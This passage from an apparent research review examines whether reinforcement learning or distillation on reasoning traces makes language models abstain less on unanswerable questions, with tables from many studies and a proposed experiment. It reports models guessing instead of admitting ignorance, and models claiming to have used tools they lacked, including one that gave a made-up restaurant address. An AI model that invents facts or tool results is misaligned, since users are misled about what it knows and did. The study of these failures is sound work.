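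A model can also notice that something is missing but misidentify it. Among the abstentions that Liu and colleagues recorded on SUM before any intervention, 85 to 92% came with a correct reason, according to a judge model. Identifying what is missing is harder in longer chains of logic. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) covers problems that take 22 steps of deduction, some with a necessary fact removed. In 84 cases, GPT-5.5 correctly concluded that a claim could not be proved, but its reasoning summary named the removed fact in only 34 of them (40.5%). In 21 others, it attributed the failed proof to facts that could be proved. On intact problems that it got wrong, it claimed that a fact was missing when it was present. OpenAI publishes only summaries of this model's reasoning, so the full traces might look better.

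A model may identify the missing information and still answer the problem. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented premises to GSM8K problems and gave them to four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters. One problem omitted the price Jones charged for some items. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", one model responded that it could not calculate the total because the problem gave no financial information. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42 without comment. Across the four models, a usable premise made them 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to call the question unanswerable.

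Madiraju accepts that $42 can be a legitimate answer to a conditional question, since the prompt contained no instruction to reject the user's premises. In R1's trace about Kyle's book, however, the user never mentioned a discount. The model introduced the 25% itself, which gave it a number to calculate with.

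## Is reinforcement learning the cause, or training on copied reasoning traces?

Reinforcement learning and trace distillation could lower abstention in different ways. Reinforcement learning can discourage only abstentions that the model itself writes. Distillation can teach the model habits it never had, such as trying one assumption after another without stopping. It could also teach the model to abstain, but only if some of the traces contain abstentions. Traces on solvable problems rarely do, and none will if developers keep only those with a correct answer.

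The two methods also differ in how strongly they train a model to answer. Let h again be the probability that a model answers a problem instead of abstaining, and p the chance that its answer is correct. Training on a trace that contains an answer raises the log-odds of answering in proportion to 1 − h, the derivative of log h with respect to those log-odds. Under a binary reward, the average increase from a sampled response is proportional to h(1 − h)p. The table shows both quantities for p = 0.5.

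| How often the model answers | Push from a copied trace | Push from a sampled response |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The two methods use different learning rates, so only the pattern within each column means much. Copying pushes hardest where the model nearly always abstains. Reinforcement learning does very little there, because the model hardly ever samples an answer that could earn a reward. A few copied traces might therefore break a firm habit of abstaining that reinforcement learning would take a long time to wear down. (This treats answering as a single choice, whereas a real trace has thousands of tokens and may settle the matter gradually.)

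The average 24-point fall in abstention that AbstentionBench reports comes from two distilled models, which were trained on a teacher model's reasoning traces, so it is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a misspecified reward explains why longer reasoning hurts abstention. For these two models, a reward could be responsible only indirectly, by shaping the teacher.

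### Fifty copied failures

Fan and colleagues propose such an indirect route. They think reinforcement learning limits response length too little, so models learn to explore far more than they need to, and distillation then passes this habit on. To test whether distillation does this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 DeepSeek R1 responses to their undefined formulas. They compared the model before and after on GSM8K problems, both intact and with a number missing.

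The fine-tuned model abstained less than the original and wrote much longer responses, both to intact problems and to problems with a missing number. It also wrote more when a number was missing than when the problem was intact, a difference the original model did not show. So fine-tuning on a small number of examples can produce this pattern, and the pattern can spread from symbolic formulas to word problems.

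However, R1 abstained on only 6% of these formulas. At that rate, about 47 of the 50 responses would have answered a question that has no answer. R1 averaged 4,757 tokens per formula, so the training set would have held roughly 240,000 tokens, mostly from failed attempts. It is not surprising that a model trained on these responses answers more unanswerable questions.

Ordinary distillation mostly uses traces from problems that have answers, and this experiment can't show whether those traces do the same damage. A run with 50 R1 responses to solvable problems would have tested that. Another run, with 50 long traces that end by pointing out what the problem is missing, would have shown whether a trace's length matters or only its conclusion. The first step of the explanation is also untested, since the experiment included no reinforcement learning.

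### Three reasoning models from one family

Fan and colleagues also tested four models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how often each model abstained on 300 mismatched stories and 50 undefined formulas.

| Model | Reasoning training | Stories | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | None | 98.3% | 44% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Distillation | 88.3% | 42% |
| s1.1 32B | Distillation | 57.0% | 18% |
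| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 56.3% | 0% |

QwQ, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did worst on both tests, but it is hard to blame any one training method for this because the two distilled models also differed widely from each other. On the stories, the R1 distillation abstained 31 percentage points more often than s1.1, which abstained on only two more problems than QwQ. The order reversed on competition problems with a premise removed, where s1.1 abstained on 15.4%, the same rate as the instruction-tuned model, and the R1 distillation on 5.8%. That set is small, so the gap is only about five problems.

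The models also had different starting points. Kirichenko and colleagues describe s1.1 as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, so its row can be read as a before-and-after comparison, which shows a fall of 41 points on the stories and 26 on the formulas. The R1 distillation's row cannot be read that way. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the distillation started from the base model, which had not gone through the instruction tuning that may have taught Qwen2.5 32B Instruct to abstain.

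The table's label for QwQ may be incomplete. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) lists QwQ among models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it may also have been fine-tuned on reasoning traces first. Yao and colleagues describe that earlier stage as standard for companies' flagship reasoning models. The three reasoning models also learned from different problems and amounts of data.

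The Qwen model distilled from R1 abstained more often than R1 itself on all four of Fan and colleagues' test sets. The gap was smallest on the stories (88.3% against 84.3%) and largest on the formulas (42% against 6%). The distilled model's rates all lay between R1's and those of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. It may have learned only part of R1's tendency to answer unanswerable problems, but the difference could also arise because R1 is a much larger model from a different family.

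Training on copied traces can even raise abstention. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on mathematical traces, abstention recall rose by 8 to 17 points. Three of the four were base models, which may have rarely abstained beforehand and so had little abstention to lose, but the Llama model was already instruction-tuned and still gained 8 points. The effect may depend on which model wrote the traces. Li and colleagues used a Qwen3 model, and the Qwen3 models that Liu and colleagues tested abstained more than the R1 distillations did. This is only a guess, because a cautious model may show little of its caution when it solves ordinary mathematics problems.

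### The same starting model, trained in different ways

Yin, Sha and colleagues also tested a distilled model on their requests for missing tools. The table compares it with the original model and the models from their two reinforcement learning runs on tool tasks. It shows how often, in percent, each model invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
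| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 |

Reinforcement learning and training on copied reasoning traces both made these failures far more common, and Yin, Sha and colleagues conclude that the effect does not depend on the training method. But the table can't show which method does more harm, because the training material also differed. The reinforcement learning runs used tool tasks, while the distilled model was trained on R1's traces.

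Writing out a trace may also cause some of these failures by itself. Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. When Yin, Sha and colleagues switched it on, the 8-billion-parameter model's failure rate with an irrelevant tool rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, while the 32-billion-parameter model's rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%. With no tool, failure rates stayed below 9% in either mode, and the 8-billion-parameter model failed on only four more of the 296 requests when it reasoned.

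Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, come closest to a direct comparison of the training methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways on the same kind of task, such as finding a place's coordinates from its phone number with a chain of lookup tools. One version learned from demonstrations in which every step worked. The other learned by GRPO, with a reward that depended mostly on whether the answer was correct.

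They then made some tasks impossible by removing a necessary condition from the request or making an essential tool fail with no substitute. Both versions rarely abstained. When a tool failed, the original model abstained in 12.2% of cases, while the version trained on demonstrations abstained in at most 0.3% at any of four checkpoints.

In Lv and colleagues' case studies, the two versions failed differently. After an error message, the version trained on demonstrations gave an unsupported answer as if the tool had worked. The GRPO version acknowledged that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then invented an answer anyway. Copying does not always stop a model from noticing problems, since s1.1 also learned by copying and expressed suspicion on every defective GSM8K problem in Fan and colleagues' tests. The difference may come from the training material, because Lv and colleagues' demonstrations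 contained no errors to notice, whereas long reasoning traces are full of doubts.

In a further experiment, Lv and colleagues altered part of the demonstration data. When some of the altered examples showed the model stopping after a fatal error, abstention on such errors rose to at least 97.8% at all four checkpoints. When they made only other alterations, such as renaming tools or adding recoverable errors, abstention stayed at about 2%. So the original loss of abstention probably came from the lack of abstentions in the demonstrations rather than from supervised training itself, at least for this kind of error.

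This still doesn't test trace distillation, because the demonstrations were short records of tool use. The starting rate of 12.2% also left little room for a fall. The two final models also differed in accuracy on the ordinary tasks, with the GRPO version at about 91% and the other at about 82%. The GRPO version was at about 82% after 160 of its 280 training steps, so comparing abstention at that checkpoint would remove the difference in accuracy.

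### Comparisons that measure accuracy instead

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models, grouped by training method, with earlier or non-reasoning versions. They tested the models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reasoning training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
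| Reinforcement learning alone | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Traces alone | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

They conclude that the full sequence generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. But they measured only accuracy, which stays the same or rises when a model replaces an "I don't know" with a guess. A fall in abstention could therefore account for some of the gains in the first row, but it can't explain the losses in the other two.

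By contrast, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* found more hallucination in DeepSeek R1, one of the four models in the first row, than in DeepSeek-V3. It also found more in QwQ and several R1 distillations than in their instruction-tuned counterparts. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the effect of the full sequence as disputed.

The two findings may be compatible, since the studies used different tests and measures. Suppose a model answers 24 of 100 questions correctly and 36 incorrectly, and declines the other 40. After training, it answers 28 correctly and 52 incorrectly, and declines 20. It is now more accurate but also states more falsehoods. Neither study reports how often the models declined, so neither can show whether this happened.

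Two of Yao and colleagues' models were trained from the same base version of Qwen2.5-32B. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which had only reinforcement learning, lost 3.8 points on SimpleQA and 5.6 on TriviaQA. The model distilled from R1 lost 2.3 and 1.1. Reinforcement learning looks worse here, but the DAPO training accepted only whole numbers as answers, which prepares a model poorly for questions about names and places.

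The two methods can also produce models of different ability from the same base model. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-32B distilled on 920 examples from R1 scored 61.2% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. DAPO, which used reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems, scored 50.6%. Any difference in abstention between two such models might come from this gap in ability. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, calls comparisons like Yao and colleagues' "pipeline-confounded" because data, rewards and optimisation all change together.

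### An experiment that would separate the causes

A proper test would start from one instruction-tuned model that abstains on about half of a set of unanswerable problems, which leaves room for a fall. Researchers would then train copies of it on the same solvable problems in four ways:

- GRPO with a binary reward
- fine-tuning on correct traces from a stronger reasoning model
- fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct solutions
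- fine-tuning on the stronger model's traces, followed by GRPO

The third copy serves as a control because any fine-tuning can change how often a model abstains, whoever wrote the training text. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, used a similar control for small models distilled on ordinary responses, without long reasoning. The models were tested on questions about social stereotypes that gave too little information to answer. Models trained on a teacher's responses kept fewer of their original abstentions than models trained on human-written responses to the same prompts. The difference was only a few points, and it disappeared where the original model abstained unreliably. Rath also found that rerunning a model without fine-tuning could turn up to 27% of its abstentions into stereotyped answers, so researchers would also need to run the starting model repeatedly.

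Researchers should save checkpoints often and compare the trained copies of the model at points where they are equally accurate on new solvable problems, even if some copies take much longer to get there. They should also measure over-abstention and trace length. The test set has to be fairly large, because detecting a 5-point difference in abstention rate between two models that abstain about half the time takes roughly 1,600 unanswerable problems for each model, assuming the usual 80% chance of detection. SUM's test set has 246, but UMWP has 2,600.

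If all four copies abstained less by about the same amount, the likely cause would be training only on solvable problems, whatever the method. If only the copies trained on the stronger model's traces changed, the better explanation would be that they picked up that model's behavior. If only the GRPO copy abstained less, that would suggest the cause was the reward or something else about learning from sampled attempts.

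A rougher version of the experiment needs no new training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. One line goes through fine-tuning on reasoning traces, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. In others, reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, and one of these uses only mathematics. Researchers could run an abstention test on all the checkpoints, then repeat it on the first line with an empty reasoning section to see how much the results depend on writing the trace. The lines were not trained on the same problems, so this could not replace the full experiment.

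The Olmo checkpoints also show that an instruction-tuned counterpart may itself have had reasoning training. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model started from the checkpoint that had already trained on reasoning traces. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and instruction-tuned models, including a larger pair, Olmo 3.1 32B. If Olmo's developers built that pair the same way, both models had learned from traces, and any gap in abstention between them must come from later training or from the reasoning they write before answering.

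## Does guessing learned on math and code spread to questions of fact?

Most of the reasoning training described so far used math or code, but people also ask models about history, medicine and the news. Two claims about how the training affects answers to such questions are easy to confuse. One is that a model stops abstaining on questions nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live. The other is that it guesses more often when it doesn't know a fact that somebody could look up.

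These claims need different tests. If nobody can answer a question, any definite answer is a mistake, so researchers only have to count abstentions. On an ordinary factual question, they also have to count right and wrong answers separately.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Song and colleagues gave their four models SelfAware's unanswerable questions after the standard training on solvable math problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each abstained on 1%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 9% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 16%. (For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gain printed beside a later result implies a rate of 20%, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

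All four models abstained more often before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate was at most about 30% at the start, as explained above, so it fell by at most about 21 points. A small fall could come from SelfAware's few arithmetic problems alone.

After training, three of the models abstained about as rarely on SelfAware as on unanswerable math. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which sometimes abstained on SelfAware but never on the math problems. These results don't consistently show that models guess less on questions outside math. Training on math can change how a model treats such questions, since Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on SelfAware was 94% when the training included unanswerable math problems, compared with 1% when it didn't.

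AbstentionBench covers many more subjects. Sixteen of its 20 datasets are outside the math and science group, including web searches that rest on a mistaken assumption, moral dilemmas, and questions about research papers that do not contain the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that both distilled reasoning models abstained less than their counterparts across the benchmark, but show results for individual datasets only in graphs.

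The averages still allow a rough check of whether abstention fell outside math and science. If each dataset counts equally, the four math and science sets make up a fifth of the average, so even a fall in abstention from 100% to zero on all four would lower it by only 20 points. The average for s1.1 was 28 points below its counterpart's, so it must have abstained less on other subjects too. The gap for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was 20 points, so it almost certainly did the same.

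One of these datasets, FreshQA, comes closer to testing models on facts they don't know. Its questions are about things that change over time, and Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the models' training data ended. Among the models they tested, the more accurate ones abstained less on these questions but more on GSM8K problems with the context removed. The models differ in many ways, so these correlations can't show a cause, but they fit the earlier suggestion that the two kinds of question need different skills.

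### Facts that a model does not know

Song and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, though the answerable ones could have tested for guessing at unknown facts. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did count abstentions on answerable questions. They gave eight models the questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA, and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and "not attempted".

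| Model | Reasoning training | Not attempted | SimpleQA accuracy | FreshQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | None | 1,136 | 6.0% | 38.3% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Copied traces | 102 | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| DeepCoder 14B | Copied traces, then reinforcement learning on code | 103 | 5.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | None | 2,492 | 5.3% | 35.2% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Copied traces | 76 | 7.3% | 36.3% |
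| Skywork-OR1 32B | Copied traces, then reinforcement learning on math | 63 | 6.8% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 480 | 21.4% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Traces and reinforcement learning | 81 | 29.7% | 53.5% |

Across SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and FreshQA's 600, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct abstained on about half, and the distilled model of the same size abstained on fewer than 2%. This is the largest gap in abstention between an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model on factual questions, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on math and code. The distilled models learned from 800,000 examples, and the 200,000 that were not reasoning traces could have taught them to answer factual questions directly. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model also started from the base model, not the instruction-tuned one.

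DeepCoder and Skywork-OR1 allow a cleaner comparison because their developers added reinforcement learning to the two distilled models. Zeng and colleagues describe the added training as code for DeepCoder and math for Skywork-OR1. Abstentions went from 102 to 103 after the code training, which is effectively no change, and from 76 to 63 after the math training, a drop of about a quarter of a percentage point.

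Neither result shows that such training is harmless, because the distilled models almost never abstained even before it. The evidence on code is especially thin because it comes mainly from this one model. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with programs tested verdicts on code, not questions of fact. A better test would train Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, which abstained 1,136 times, on code alone.

Yin, Fu and colleagues came close to running the equivalent experiment for math. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 math problems with a binary reward. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, so math training clearly affected its performance in another subject. Its score on GPQA-Diamond stayed at 43.4%. But GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, and the study reports only accuracy, so the model could have started guessing more or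 less often without its score changing.

Another run in the same study used questions from many subjects, including economics and history. A response earned 1 point if its answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it was wrong, and lost half a point if the checking program found no final answer. A model that explained why it could not answer, without stating a final answer, would therefore have scored lower than one that guessed wrongly. Rewards like this could directly discourage models from abstaining on factual questions, even if no habit of guessing spreads from math.

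### When fewer abstentions bring more correct answers

A model that abstains less can give more correct answers, not just more wrong ones. If Zeng and colleagues' accuracy figures cover all the questions, the 32-billion-parameter distillation gave about 4,300 wrong answers, compared with 2,000 from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The two gave similar numbers of correct answers, so the distillation mostly replaced abstentions with wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on about 400 fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it gave about 370 more correct answers, and both gave roughly 3,200 wrong ones.

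One explanation is that reasoning helped R1 retrieve facts it had already learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys? (2026)* argues that this is the main way reasoning helps with factual questions. It also considers the less useful possibility that reasoning only makes answers more varied. A model that always gave the same wrong city for Oasis's first show might then give the right one in two attempts out of eight. Variety alone makes at least one correct attempt more likely, but it can't make a model consistently right. The small distilled models may have had fewer facts to retrieve, which would explain why answering more questions helped them so little.

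Some of the extra errors may come from faulty reasoning rather than guessing. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* examined 200 hallucinations on HaluEval, where models judge which answer is factually correct, and traced most of them to incorrect reasoning steps.

Zeng and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, and compared this with how often they were right. On SimpleQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.702 to 0.624 after Skywork-OR1's math training, and from 0.719 to 0.705 after DeepCoder's code training. So reinforcement learning made the models' stated confidence slightly more accurate, but their abstention rates stayed near zero. Skywork-OR1's gap was still very large, about the same as that of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct (0.623).

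*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet (2025)* gives further evidence that reasoning does not always increase guessing. It compared several models with reasoning on and off, using SimpleQA and FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts. Most of the models gave fewer false answers with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer on FRAMES but not on SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more, partly because it had abstained on over 58% of questions with reasoning off. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on FRAMES, where it abstained on 75% of questions at its lowest reasoning setting.

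The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash agree with those in *DeclineCraft*. As in that test, the model had already been trained to reason, whether reasoning was switched on or off, and this training might make it guess more even with reasoning off.

Newer open models can still guess often. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and allowed it to abstain. The model rarely did, and only 22.3% of the answers it attempted were correct. This shows a high rate of guessing but not its cause, because there is no comparison with the model before its reasoning training.

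### From arithmetic to missing tools

The rise in invented and misused tools after training on GSM8K alone, described above, is the strongest evidence that a habit can spread beyond math. Yin, Sha and colleagues plot this rise but don't give the numbers.

Many of these requests are also questions of fact, such as the address of a particular restaurant. The judge counted a response as a failure if the model simply answered, since the model could not have looked it up. Before the added training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded to one such request by claiming to have used the tool and giving the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". So part of the rise after GSM8K training is probably a rise in invented facts.

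But in the test with no tools, the user names a tool and asks the model to use it. A model may go along with the suggestion that the tool exists, which is closer to accepting a false premise than to misjudging what it knows. An ordinary factual question contains no such suggestion. Nobody ran the GSM8K-trained model on SimpleQA or a similar test.

Yin, Sha and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations before and after training, using centered kernel alignment. This measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs, and equals 1 when the representations are identical apart from rotation and scale. After GSM8K training, the similarity to the original model stayed above 0.9 on math problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. They suggest that training on math damaged how the model handles tools.

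A further test makes this explanation less convincing. Training the model on tool tasks instead reduced similarity in the early layers to about 0.86 to 0.88 on both tool requests and math problems. Training on a subject therefore doesn't always keep the model's representations of that subject stable. The model also invented more tools after this training, but the similarity measure can't show whether the change in representations was the cause.

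They found smaller gaps in most of the newer or larger pairs of models they tested. The table shows how often, in percent, each model invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

| Models | No tool: instruction-tuned | No tool: reasoning | Irrelevant tool: instruction-tuned | Irrelevant tool: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (July 2025 versions) | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3 235B (July 2025 versions) | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
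| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

The reasoning version did worse in every comparison. With an irrelevant tool, the gaps were 6 to 9 points. With no tool, only the smallest model had a gap of more than 7 points. These models were all trained on far more than math, so only the GSM8K run shows guessing spreading from math alone.

### Training on facts and testing on reasoning

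If rewards for correct answers teach a general habit of answering, the habit should also spread from factual questions to reasoning. *KARL* includes this experiment as a baseline for its method. The baseline used GRPO with a binary reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real web searches.

The table shows Qwen's results in percent. TriviaQA and the biomedical test BioASQ also consist of factual questions. BIG-Bench Hard is a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks.

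| Test | Abstained before | Abstained after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 32.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 63.0 |
| TriviaQA | 17.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 35.8 |
| BioASQ | 21.8 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 39.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.5 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5.8 | 0.1 | 26.7 | 28.4 |

Abstention disappeared almost completely, including on reasoning tasks that were not in the training data. Llama also stopped abstaining on all five tests, though before training it had abstained on at most 6% of the questions in any of them. Its wrong answers on NaturalQuestions fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it got many more questions right. Judged only by its wrong answers, Llama would seem more honest after training, even though it now guessed whenever it didn't know.

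The experiment shows that a habit of answering can spread from facts to reasoning. It doesn't show that the models became more likely to answer problems with a missing premise, because the reasoning tasks all had answers. Most of the abstentions the models gave up were therefore needless. On BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen's abstention rate fell by 5.7 points, while its correct answers rose by 4.0 points and its wrong answers by 1.7.

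Supervised training on the correct answers to NaturalQuestions also reduced abstention to zero on every factual test, so reinforcement learning was not necessary for this effect. The effect of supervised training on the reasoning tasks is unknown. During the reinforcement learning run, Llama's abstention reached zero early, while its accuracy kept rising, so learning the answers was not what made it stop abstaining.

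Similar training has the same effect on models that can search for information. *To Answer or to Abstain (2026)* trained search agents by reinforcement learning only on answerable questions. The agents declined to answer just 0.5% of the test questions and answered 52.3% wrongly.

Training on factual questions can also reinforce false statements that the model made up itself, a harm that may be less common in math. GRPO sometimes did this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training (2026)*. The researchers then replaced one wrong option in each multiple-choice question with "None of the above". After a false statement had been reinforced, the model was much less likely to choose this option when it should have.

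The hardest training questions did the most damage, because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. If four of eight responses are correct, each of them gets an advantage of 1, but if only one is correct, it gets 2.65. Any false statement in that response is reinforced just as strongly. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model reduced memorisation of these false statements by only 0.52 points on average. A model trained this way may learn a particular falsehood, which is different from learning a general habit of guessing.

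### How often the latest models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. Calculated the same way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on NaturalQuestions rose from 58% to 100% in the *KARL* experiment.

The firm also publishes an index that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, only three of 36 models scored above zero in a 2025 report on the index. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

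Artificial Analysis published the rates below. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
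| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

A model with a lower rate can still give more false answers if it knows less. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, giving 236 wrong answers. Another answers 300 correctly and guesses on 50% of the rest, giving 350. The rate also doesn't measure needless caution, since a model that never answered would score 0%.

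All four models reason well, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%, so strong reasoning doesn't prevent guessing or make a high rate inevitable. The figures don't show what produced the low rates. Google may have lowered them by rewarding abstention on factual questions, training on different data or adding a separate stage to make its models more cautious.

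## Which kinds of unanswerable question do reasoning models still recognise?

Models recognise some kinds of unanswerable question far more often than others. AbstentionBench sorts its questions into six categories, and the table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on each. Kirichenko and colleagues give figures by category only for this model.

| Category | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example | Recall |
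|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | What is the current audience score of a TV series' latest season? | 95% |
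| Subjective | The answer depends on opinion or experience | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | 73% |
| Underspecified context | The background information omits something necessary | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | 69% |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | 82% |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is an instruction-tuned model, so these figures only show which categories were hard without reasoning training. The paper graphs results for the two reasoning models and their counterparts by dataset, but doesn't break them down by category. The Llama figures are also rough. On a smaller version of the benchmark, with 100 questions per dataset, the same model's recall was 74% on stale questions instead of 95%, and 65% on subjective ones instead of 73%.

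Recall on stale questions may be high partly because chat models often include a stock disclaimer about when their training data ended. The judge can count this disclaimer as abstention even if an approximate answer follows. In the Tülu 3 models, later training also led to more needless abstention on stale questions. A model can therefore achieve high recall on these questions without identifying which facts have changed.

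Tsvilodub and colleagues report how often reasoning models abstain, but for only two groups of unanswerable questions. Before further training, their models with about 4 billion parameters abstained on 46% of questions that were subjective or had a false premise, and on 69% of the other unanswerable questions from AbstentionBench. Training that rewarded abstention narrowed this gap from 23 percentage points to between 11 and 16, depending on the reward.

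The prompt may have caused part of the gap, because its warning about insufficient information fits questions with a missing fact much better than questions with a false premise or questions about taste. The first group was also small, at about 85 of the 500 test questions. Still, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, also did worst on false premises, so reasoning training probably did not create this weakness.

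### Disputable labels

The categories overlap, as Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge. The question of when *Game of Thrones* is coming to Netflix is labelled "false premise". The premise was false when the question was labelled, but a new streaming deal could make it true, so the question could equally be labelled "stale". A request for film recommendations based on personal data that the model doesn't have is labelled "subjective", although the obvious problem is the missing data. A request to translate an audio file is labelled "answer unknown", even though anyone who could hear the recording and spoke Italian could translate it.

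The right response can also be unclear. When asked about the most innovative inventor, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct replied that the choice is subjective and then listed several candidates. The paper presents this as a good example of abstention, but many users would call it an answer.

### Unknown futures and missing patients

Models had the highest recall on Known Unknowns, a set of questions about topics such as future events and unsolved problems. Recall was lowest, close to zero, on MediQ, the multiple-choice medical questions with no patient information.

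The list of options may explain much of MediQ's difficulty. If a question asks which of four drugs to prescribe, a model can pick the one doctors use most often without knowing anything about the patient. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected another dataset because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions made sense without their context, and some of MediQ's questions may likewise have a defensible answer.

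Kirichenko and colleagues made three datasets of unanswerable problems by deleting the text before the final question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 91% of the altered GSM8K problems, which have no answer options, compared with 70% of the multiple-choice maths questions from MMLU and 53% of the multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. OpenAI's o1 also did best on GSM8K. The datasets differ in subject and difficulty too, so the gap can't be attributed to the answer options alone.

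One altered GPQA question asks only where "they" met and where "the chain" is heading, and offers four pairs of places as answers, such as "ribosome to the proteasome". The reasoning model s1.1 chose that pair, then described a damaged protein that is tagged at the ribosome and sent to the proteasome for destruction. The answer options gave the model enough information to invent the context missing from the question.

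GSM8K and MediQ belong to the underspecified context category, as do 10 of the benchmark's other 28 datasets and subsets. The range within this category, from near zero to 91%, is wider than the range of the six averages in the table, so the category alone is a poor guide to whether a model will abstain.

### Four defects in mathematics

Fan and colleagues compared four ways of making a maths problem unanswerable. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each of three models abstained. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind current ones.

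| Defect | DeepSeek R1 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story paired with another problem's question | 84.3 | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| Formula with an undefined letter | 6 | 78 | 70 |
| Number removed from a GSM8K problem | 16.5 | 55.7 | 46.9 |
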